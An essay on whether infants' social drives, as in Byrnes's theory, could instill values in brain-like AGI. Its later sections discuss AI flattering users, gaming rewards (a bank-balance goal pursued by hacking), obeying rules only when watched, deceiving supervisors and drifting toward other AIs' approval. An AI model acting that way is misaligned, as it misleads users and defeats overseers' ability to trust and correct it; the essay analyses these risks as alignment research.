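Some psychologists think that infants start with knowledge, though not of grammar. Elizabeth Spelke argues that they have a few systems of *core knowledge* for things such as objects, agents, number and space. An infant with core knowledge of objects expects a ball to still exist after it rolls behind a screen. In 2017, Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued that machines should likewise have a basic grasp of physics and of other minds early on, whether it is innate or learned quickly.

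Such knowledge would help a child learn words. A child who already divides the world into objects and people who want things has far fewer possible meanings to consider when her father says "colander" as he reaches for one. She would also have some idea of why he was reaching for it.

Tenenbaum still wants machines to start with basic models of the world and add to them by interacting with it. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that a team led by his colleague Vikash Mansinghka entered a competition to give machines an infant's common sense, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Their program combined a neural network with a model that infers what an agent probably wants from what it does. It succeeded on 98% of a series of tasks based on infant development.

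The result shows that engineers can build this kind of knowledge into a model and that it works on simple tests, but not that infants are born with it. Andreas also says that building such models is slow and laborious. Hand-built knowledge has a poor record in AI, and Marblestone recalls the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that simple, general methods tend to beat it when they have enough data and computing power.

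Some of the best evidence that animals are born with knowledge comes from chicks. In a 2024 preprint, Justin Wood, Spelke and their colleagues raised newly hatched chicks in a virtual world where objects that went out of sight reappeared somewhere else. The chicks saw thousands of these events and never saw an object behave normally. When tested, they still behaved as if hidden objects stay where they are. If they had learned about objects from scratch, they should have expected hidden objects to reappear elsewhere.

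Byrnes asks of such claims whether the behaviour is real, whether the animal could have learned it, and which part of the brain produces it. The chick experiment is good evidence against learning, because the chicks' experience contradicted what they seemed to know. It doesn't show which part of the brain is responsible, and Byrnes's theory would allow the brainstem to keep track of hidden objects. That would be consistent with his account of the cortex, but not with the slogan "drives rather than knowledge", because the chick would still have hatched with knowledge of objects in its Steering Subsystem. Human infants may have less of this knowledge, since they don't have to walk and feed themselves soon after birth.

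### Artificial agents with social drives

Researchers can also give a machine a drive and observe the effects. In 2019, Natasha Jaques and her colleagues had small groups of simulated agents play games in which they collected apples. In one game, apples grew only if some of the agents spent time cleaning a river. Besides the reward for apples, some agents got a reward for influencing what the others did.

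To calculate it, the program compares how likely another agent is to take each action, given what the first agent has just done, with how likely it would be on average over everything the first agent could have done instead. For one other agent, the reward is

Σ p(action | what the first agent did) × log₂ [p(action | what the first agent did) / p(action on average)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a second agent normally heads for the apples 50% of the time, but 90% of the time when the first agent moves left. The first agent then earns a reward of 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 for moving left. If the second agent ignored the first, the reward would be zero.

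Groups that included agents with this drive collected more in total than ordinary groups. In one case, an influential agent moved only when going after an apple, so the others could treat its movement as a sign that apples were around. Nobody programmed this signal. The agents developed it because one of them gained from being noticed, though it is still far from being a word.

The reward does not depend on whether the influence is welcome. If the first agent's move made the second one *avoid* the apples 90% of the time, the sum would again be 0.53. Jaques's agents helped one another because these games rewarded cooperation, and the same drive could reward bullying in a different game.

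Social behaviour can also appear without a social drive. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* describes neural networks that controlled artificial fish in virtual tanks. The networks were rewarded for curiosity, but the fish began to swim in groups and to prefer members of their own group. Other fish are probably the most interesting things in a bare tank. A baby's surroundings are more varied, but people may hold her attention partly for the same reason. The babbling of babies at a toy car also suggests this.

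### What a machine can do and what it wants

Byrnes thinks that an AGI needs few of the human drives to become intelligent. His list of drives that may be essential includes curiosity and perhaps an inclination to attend to people, language and technology. With curiosity alone, he says, a machine might spend forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. A program that could roughly tell speech from other sounds, which he considers trivial to build, would be enough to direct it. Even these drives might matter only early on, because a machine that already knows a lot will look for new information that is useful for its other goals.

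Byrnes leaves affection, guilt, loyalty and a sense of fairness off his list. He cites people he calls high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of these feelings but can talk, plan and do science. His evidence comes partly from people he has known, and he grants that they still take an interest in others, if only to manipulate them. Although they also grew up among people who talked to them, their example is a fair reason to doubt that intelligence requires kindness.

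Of the three jobs of a social drive, Byrnes's machine needs help mainly with selecting input. It could practise speaking out of curiosity and grade its own attempts by whether they achieved its goals. That might be enough for fluent language, but we still wouldn't know what the machine would use the language for.

The argument from infants tends to treat these two conclusions as one, but social drives may be unnecessary for competence and still determine what a competent machine tries to do. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who divides the brain in much the same way as Byrnes, has argued that an artificial cortex would be safe because a model of the world, like a map, has no goals. Byrnes agrees that such a model has no goals but replies that nobody plans to build a cortex on its own. A useful machine has to act, so somebody has to give it a Steering Subsystem, and the contents of that subsystem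 will shape its goals.

He imagines a programmer who rewards a machine for increasing a bank balance. The reward works well while the machine is weak, but later the machine may discover that it can also raise the balance by borrowing money or breaking into the bank's website. By then it may have learned a lot about people, including what they mean by honesty, because this helps it deal with them. Its goal would still be to raise the balance, even if its designers had copied all that knowledge from an earlier machine or built some of it in by hand.

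## What does the language case imply for instilling values?

A child raised in Osaka learns Japanese, but would have learned Kaluli in a Kaluli village. Perhaps the social drives that help children learn language could also help instill values. The designers of a brain-like AGI would then give it a liking for people and their responses and let it grow up among them. It would pick up its community's values much as a child picks up its community's words, so the designers would not have to write down everything that honesty or fairness requires, which nobody knows how to do.

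Drives alone don't seem to explain even how children learn grammar, so expecting them to instill values in a machine is already ambitious. "Picking up values" is also vague. A machine with a social drive might learn what people value, behave in ways they approve of, or care about people for their own sake. People can do any of these without the others. A con artist knows what his victim values, a clerk may behave well only while the manager is watching, and an uncle can love his niece without knowing what she wants.

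The language evidence best supports the idea that a social drive helps a machine learn what people value. People reveal their values in what they say and do, so a machine that attends to people gets more evidence about those values, just as an attentive child hears more words. But the drive may not be necessary. Language models, which learn from text without any interest in people, can describe human values in detail, and some autistic children learn much of a language with little conversation.

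Some evidence supports the idea that a drive makes learners behave in ways others approve of. Babies change how they babble when people answer, and young finches copy their father's song better when a female responds to their practice. But a child could learn perfect Japanese from a grandmother she dislikes, and none of these experiments tested whether the learner came to care about anyone.

Research on norms has a similar gap. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have passed on norms since early in human history by acting as reward and punishment. It defines a norm simply as a regularity in behaviour, so its argument, if right, explains only why people conform. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* separates learning a community's rules from obeying them and from punishing people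 who break them. Someone can do all three without caring about other people.

### Words are free, but honesty can be expensive

Speakers gain by using the same words as everyone else. If a girl asks for a "spoon" when she wants a colander, people hand her the wrong thing, so she has a reason to say "colander" whether or not she cares about anyone. Her community's language is what the philosopher David Lewis called a convention, a solution to a problem in which everyone does best by doing what the others do.

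Some values work like this, such as waiting your turn in a conversation. Many others can require a person to give something up. Suppose the girl finds a wallet containing £100. If she keeps it and someone finds out, their disapproval will feel as bad to her as losing £400. If she cares only about the money and the disapproval, she will return the wallet only if the chance of being found out is more than 100/400, or 25%. On an empty street, where the chance is lower than that, she will keep it, even though she knows that people value honesty.

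A drive to match other people therefore instills values less easily than it teaches words. Learning words already benefits a child, but when a value requires her to give something up, the drive has to outweigh what she could gain by ignoring that value. A more capable learner can often gain more by ignoring it and hide this better.

### Whose accent does a child copy?

Children's social drives don't lead them to copy everyone equally, as their accents show. In the 1990s, the linguists Paul Kerswill and Ann Williams recorded 48 children aged 4, 8 and 12, and each child's main caregiver, in Milton Keynes, an English new town where most families had moved from elsewhere. The four-year-olds tended to pronounce vowels such as the one in *goat* like their caregivers, while the older children sounded more like one another.

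The need to be understood can't be the reason, since the children's parents could understand them in either accent. The older children may have wanted to sound like their friends, or they may have heard them more after starting school. Simon Baron-Cohen and Ruth Staunton's 1994 study partly supports the first explanation. They compared autistic children in England whose mothers had foreign accents with the children's non-autistic siblings. Most of the autistic children had their mother's accent, while most of the siblings sounded like other local children. But autistic children may spend less time with other children, so exposure could explain part of the difference.

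Wanting to sound like other children doesn't guarantee that a child will. Arvilla Payne studied families who had moved to a suburb of Philadelphia, where *mad* and *sad* don't rhyme. Children who arrived young soon picked up many of the local vowels, but hardly any fully learned which words take which kind of *a* unless their parents had grown up in the area. If children learn values in a similar way, a newcomer might learn a community's conspicuous rules and miss the exceptions.

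A child raised by loving parents can therefore end up speaking like someone else. Byrnes thinks the same is true of norms. In *Social drives 2* (2025), he writes that 13-year-olds tend to find 40-year-olds irrelevant and 17-year-olds impressive, and to copy the 17-year-olds' norms. He offers this as an everyday observation rather than a research finding, but it fits the evidence on accents.

For an AGI, other AIs might play the role of the older children. Thousands of copies of one system could exchange far more messages with each other than with people, and they would have more in common with each other. A commenter on Byrnes's post *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) asks what would happen if an AI sought the approval of its fellow AIs rather than of humans. The group's values might then drift. Designers would have to control whose approval the AI seeks, and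 parents can't reliably control even whose accent their children pick up.

### Learning to please the judge

Designers can't see whether a machine shares people's values, so they can't reward it directly for doing so. They can reward signs of approval, such as a smile, a high rating or thanks. But a learner gets the same reward whether it earns the sign honestly or produces it some other way, so it may pursue the sign itself. Even the small language models trained on caregivers' predicted reactions had this problem, as rewarding them for warm replies made their grammar slightly worse.

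Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and one result is *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and her colleagues asked 11 AI models for advice about things people had done. The models endorsed the users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

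The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. People who got flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated these answers as better, trusted the AI more and were keener to use it again.

This shows why approval is risky to reward. People preferred the answers that served them badly, so a system trained to raise their ratings would learn to flatter them. Cheng and colleagues didn't compare the same models before and after such training, so their study can't show how much of the flattery the training caused. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is more direct evidence. In April 2025, it withdrew an update because the model had become too flattering. It later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened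 the training that kept flattery in check. Its account also implies that other training can restrain flattery.

Children start learning from approval at an earlier stage than chatbots do. A baby enjoys being answered before she knows any words, and the answers affect what she learns next. Developers train a chatbot on approval only after it has learned language from text, which has also taught it a lot about what people value and how they flatter each other. By then it can earn approval in many ways, some of them dishonest, and training can just make some of these more common. A baby can barely deceive the adults who judge her at first, and they have years to catch her as she learns how.

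Today's chatbots mostly learn what people value without a social drive, before training on approval affects how they behave. The analogy with infants therefore doesn't describe how companies make them. A brain-like AGI could learn in the same order as a child, with approval mattering from the start, though that alone wouldn't stop it from learning to flatter people later.

### Sympathy and approval as rewards

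Byrnes has tried to work out what a more human-like social reward would be. He proposes that a single circuit in the Steering Subsystem, the part of the brain that supplies innate drives, produces much of human kindness and of the wish to be liked. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds, based on whether a person sees someone else as a friend or an enemy and whether that other person is thinking about them.

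| How the person sees the other | The other is not thinking about the person | The other is thinking about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | *Sympathy Reward*: the friend's happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | *Approval Reward*: being liked or admired feels good and being disliked feels bad |
| Enemy | *Schadenfreude Reward*: the enemy's suffering feels good | *Provocation Reward*: picking a fight feels good |

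The circuit is hypothetical. As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has yet found the groups of neurons that would track friends and enemies.

Sympathy Reward comes closest to caring about people for their own sake. But it rewards a person when others *seem* happy, so someone can escape the bad feeling of seeing a friend suffer without helping, by looking away, persuading themselves that the friend is fine, or no longer thinking of the friend as fully human. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things, and that it is harder to explain why anyone keeps paying attention to a friend in pain. Part of his answer is that people like to imagine others admiring their compassion.

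Sympathy can also conflict with what people value. Byrnes points out that it gives us some motive to slip a harmless antidepressant, if one existed, into an unhappy person's drink without asking. He thinks our desire for approval usually stops us. A machine with sympathy alone might try to make people happy in ways they would hate.

Some researchers think sympathy might appear without a special drive. Beren Millidge argues that a brain that learns to predict its own rewards will naturally respond to other people's feelings as if they were its own. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that a learner can easily tell its own experiences from someone else's, just as people can like feta and dislike tofu although the two look similar. A machine might wince at first when it saw someone in pain, but if nothing bad happened to it, it would learn to stop. His reply is plausible, so designers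 shouldn't count on sympathy appearing by itself.

### When nobody is watching

Byrnes thinks Approval Reward can make people honest even when they are alone, because it responds to thoughts as well as to events. But he accepts that it also often leads people to seek credit, avoid blame, lie and flatter.

He explains how with a spider. Genes can build a detector in the brainstem that responds to the sight of a large spider, but they can't build one for the knowledge that a spider is somewhere behind you. If fear depended only on the first detector, you could feel safe by closing your eyes. Brains avoid this, he thinks, by using learned circuits that Asterisk describes under his name for them, *Thought Assessors*. For approval, the process would work roughly like this:

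1. A friend is present and seems pleased with what a child is doing. An innate circuit responds, and the child feels good.
2. Thought Assessors receive signals from many neurons in the learning part of the brain and try to predict how the innate circuits will respond. They keep the connections that help them predict correctly.
3. Later, when the child merely imagines the friend's reaction, similar neurons become active. The Thought Assessors make the innate circuit respond again, more weakly.
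4. The child now feels good about doing what the friend would admire, even if the friend never finds out. Byrnes thinks this is what pride is.

In the wallet example, suppose that imagining her friends' disapproval bothers the girl as much as losing £40, whether or not anyone finds out. She now returns the wallet if 40 + 400*p* is more than 100, where *p* is the chance of being found out, so she returns it if that chance is above 15%, rather than above 25% as before. If the wallet contains £500, she keeps it even if she is certain to be caught, since 40 + 400 is less than 500. Imagined approval can thus favour honesty without guaranteeing it. Byrnes similarly says that its effect might be very small.

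This differs from how researchers usually reward machines. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes imagines someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice a robot following rules. He thinks the robot would learn a "desire to be noticed following the rules", with no objection to breaking them in secret. Human Approval Reward also depends on a person's thoughts and plans, which are harder to fake than behavior.

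The 2026 post that prompted the question about fellow AIs describes how this could prevent deception. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines that Hugh would be appalled by it *now*, so the plan feels bad before he can carry it out. A machine that judged its plans this way would have some reason not to manipulate its supervisors, even if manipulation would win their approval later. Byrnes grants that Alex might deceive Hugh anyway if he had strong enough reasons.

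The imagined Hugh also has to resemble the real one. A commenter on the post objected that if imagined approval differs from what is good, nothing corrects it. Language learners are better off, because a child who misunderstands a word soon confuses someone. If Alex wrongly imagines that Hugh would excuse a certain lie, he can tell it, feel proud and never discover his mistake. Byrnes replied that the post contains no plan for making AGI safe. He wants to understand how people can sometimes act on their self-image even when they will lose others' approval, in case something similar is possible in a machine.

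This is a reasonable aim, but the objection still applies to anything designers might build on it. People can also change whose approval they imagine. A commenter on the earlier post reported deliberately replacing the person he imagined with a fictional character, after which he began to feel proud of selfish actions. One person's account of his own mind is weak evidence, but an AGI might be much better than people at changing its own standards.

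### Why rules need enforcers

Communities also keep people honest by punishing dishonest people, even though punishing someone usually takes effort or carries some risk. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward explains this too. If Carol admires Doris, and Doris values honesty, Carol can impress Doris by getting angry with a liar.

A commenter on *Social drives 2* pointed out that this works only if Doris already takes anger at liars as a sign that someone values honesty. So the wish for approval could sustain punishment but couldn't have started it. Byrnes accepted the point and suggested an earlier stage in which people simply get angry with anyone who makes their lives worse. Others notice the pattern and learn to take anger as a sign of what the angry person cares about. Someone like Carol can then use anger to win approval. The commenter found this plausible, though Byrnes hasn't worked out how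 the first stage happens in the brain.

Languages hardly need enforcers, because someone who ignores the conventions is harder to understand. Byrnes thinks societies can maintain values that require sacrifice because the great majority of people take pride in following norms and will act against the few who break them. He expects AGIs without Approval Reward to follow rules only when doing so benefits them. A community made up largely of such AGIs couldn't rely on them to enforce its norms.

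### Would it work in a machine?

Even if Byrnes is right about people, the same rewards might not have the same effects in an AGI. One possible failure he lists in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* is an AGI that cares about the wrong set of beings. People's moral concern can exclude slaves and include teddy bears, so an AGI's could presumably also be too narrow or too broad.

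He also worries that human honesty and helpfulness may depend on a balance of power. People live among others who are about as capable as they are and can often catch them if they cheat. A superintelligent machine might have little to fear from people and little need for them. Children always need other speakers to talk to, so language learning tells us almost nothing about a learner with so little need for others.

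Designers might leave out some human social drives. They could make the machine see everyone as a friend, so it would take no pleasure in other people's suffering. But Byrnes suspects that people understand one another's emotions partly by briefly simulating them, so a machine that had never felt spite might misread it in others. He thinks designers might have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training.

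When a commenter asked whether an AGI might game its own sense of approval or find clever ways to fool people, Byrnes said he had "strong concerns" that Approval Reward wouldn't work in an AGI, though he couldn't prove it. Nobody knows exactly how it works in humans, and an AGI wouldn't grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society. In an earlier talk to the research group EleutherAI, Byrnes said that social instincts won't appear in AGI by default. Someone would have to work out how they function and then persuade the programmers to include them.
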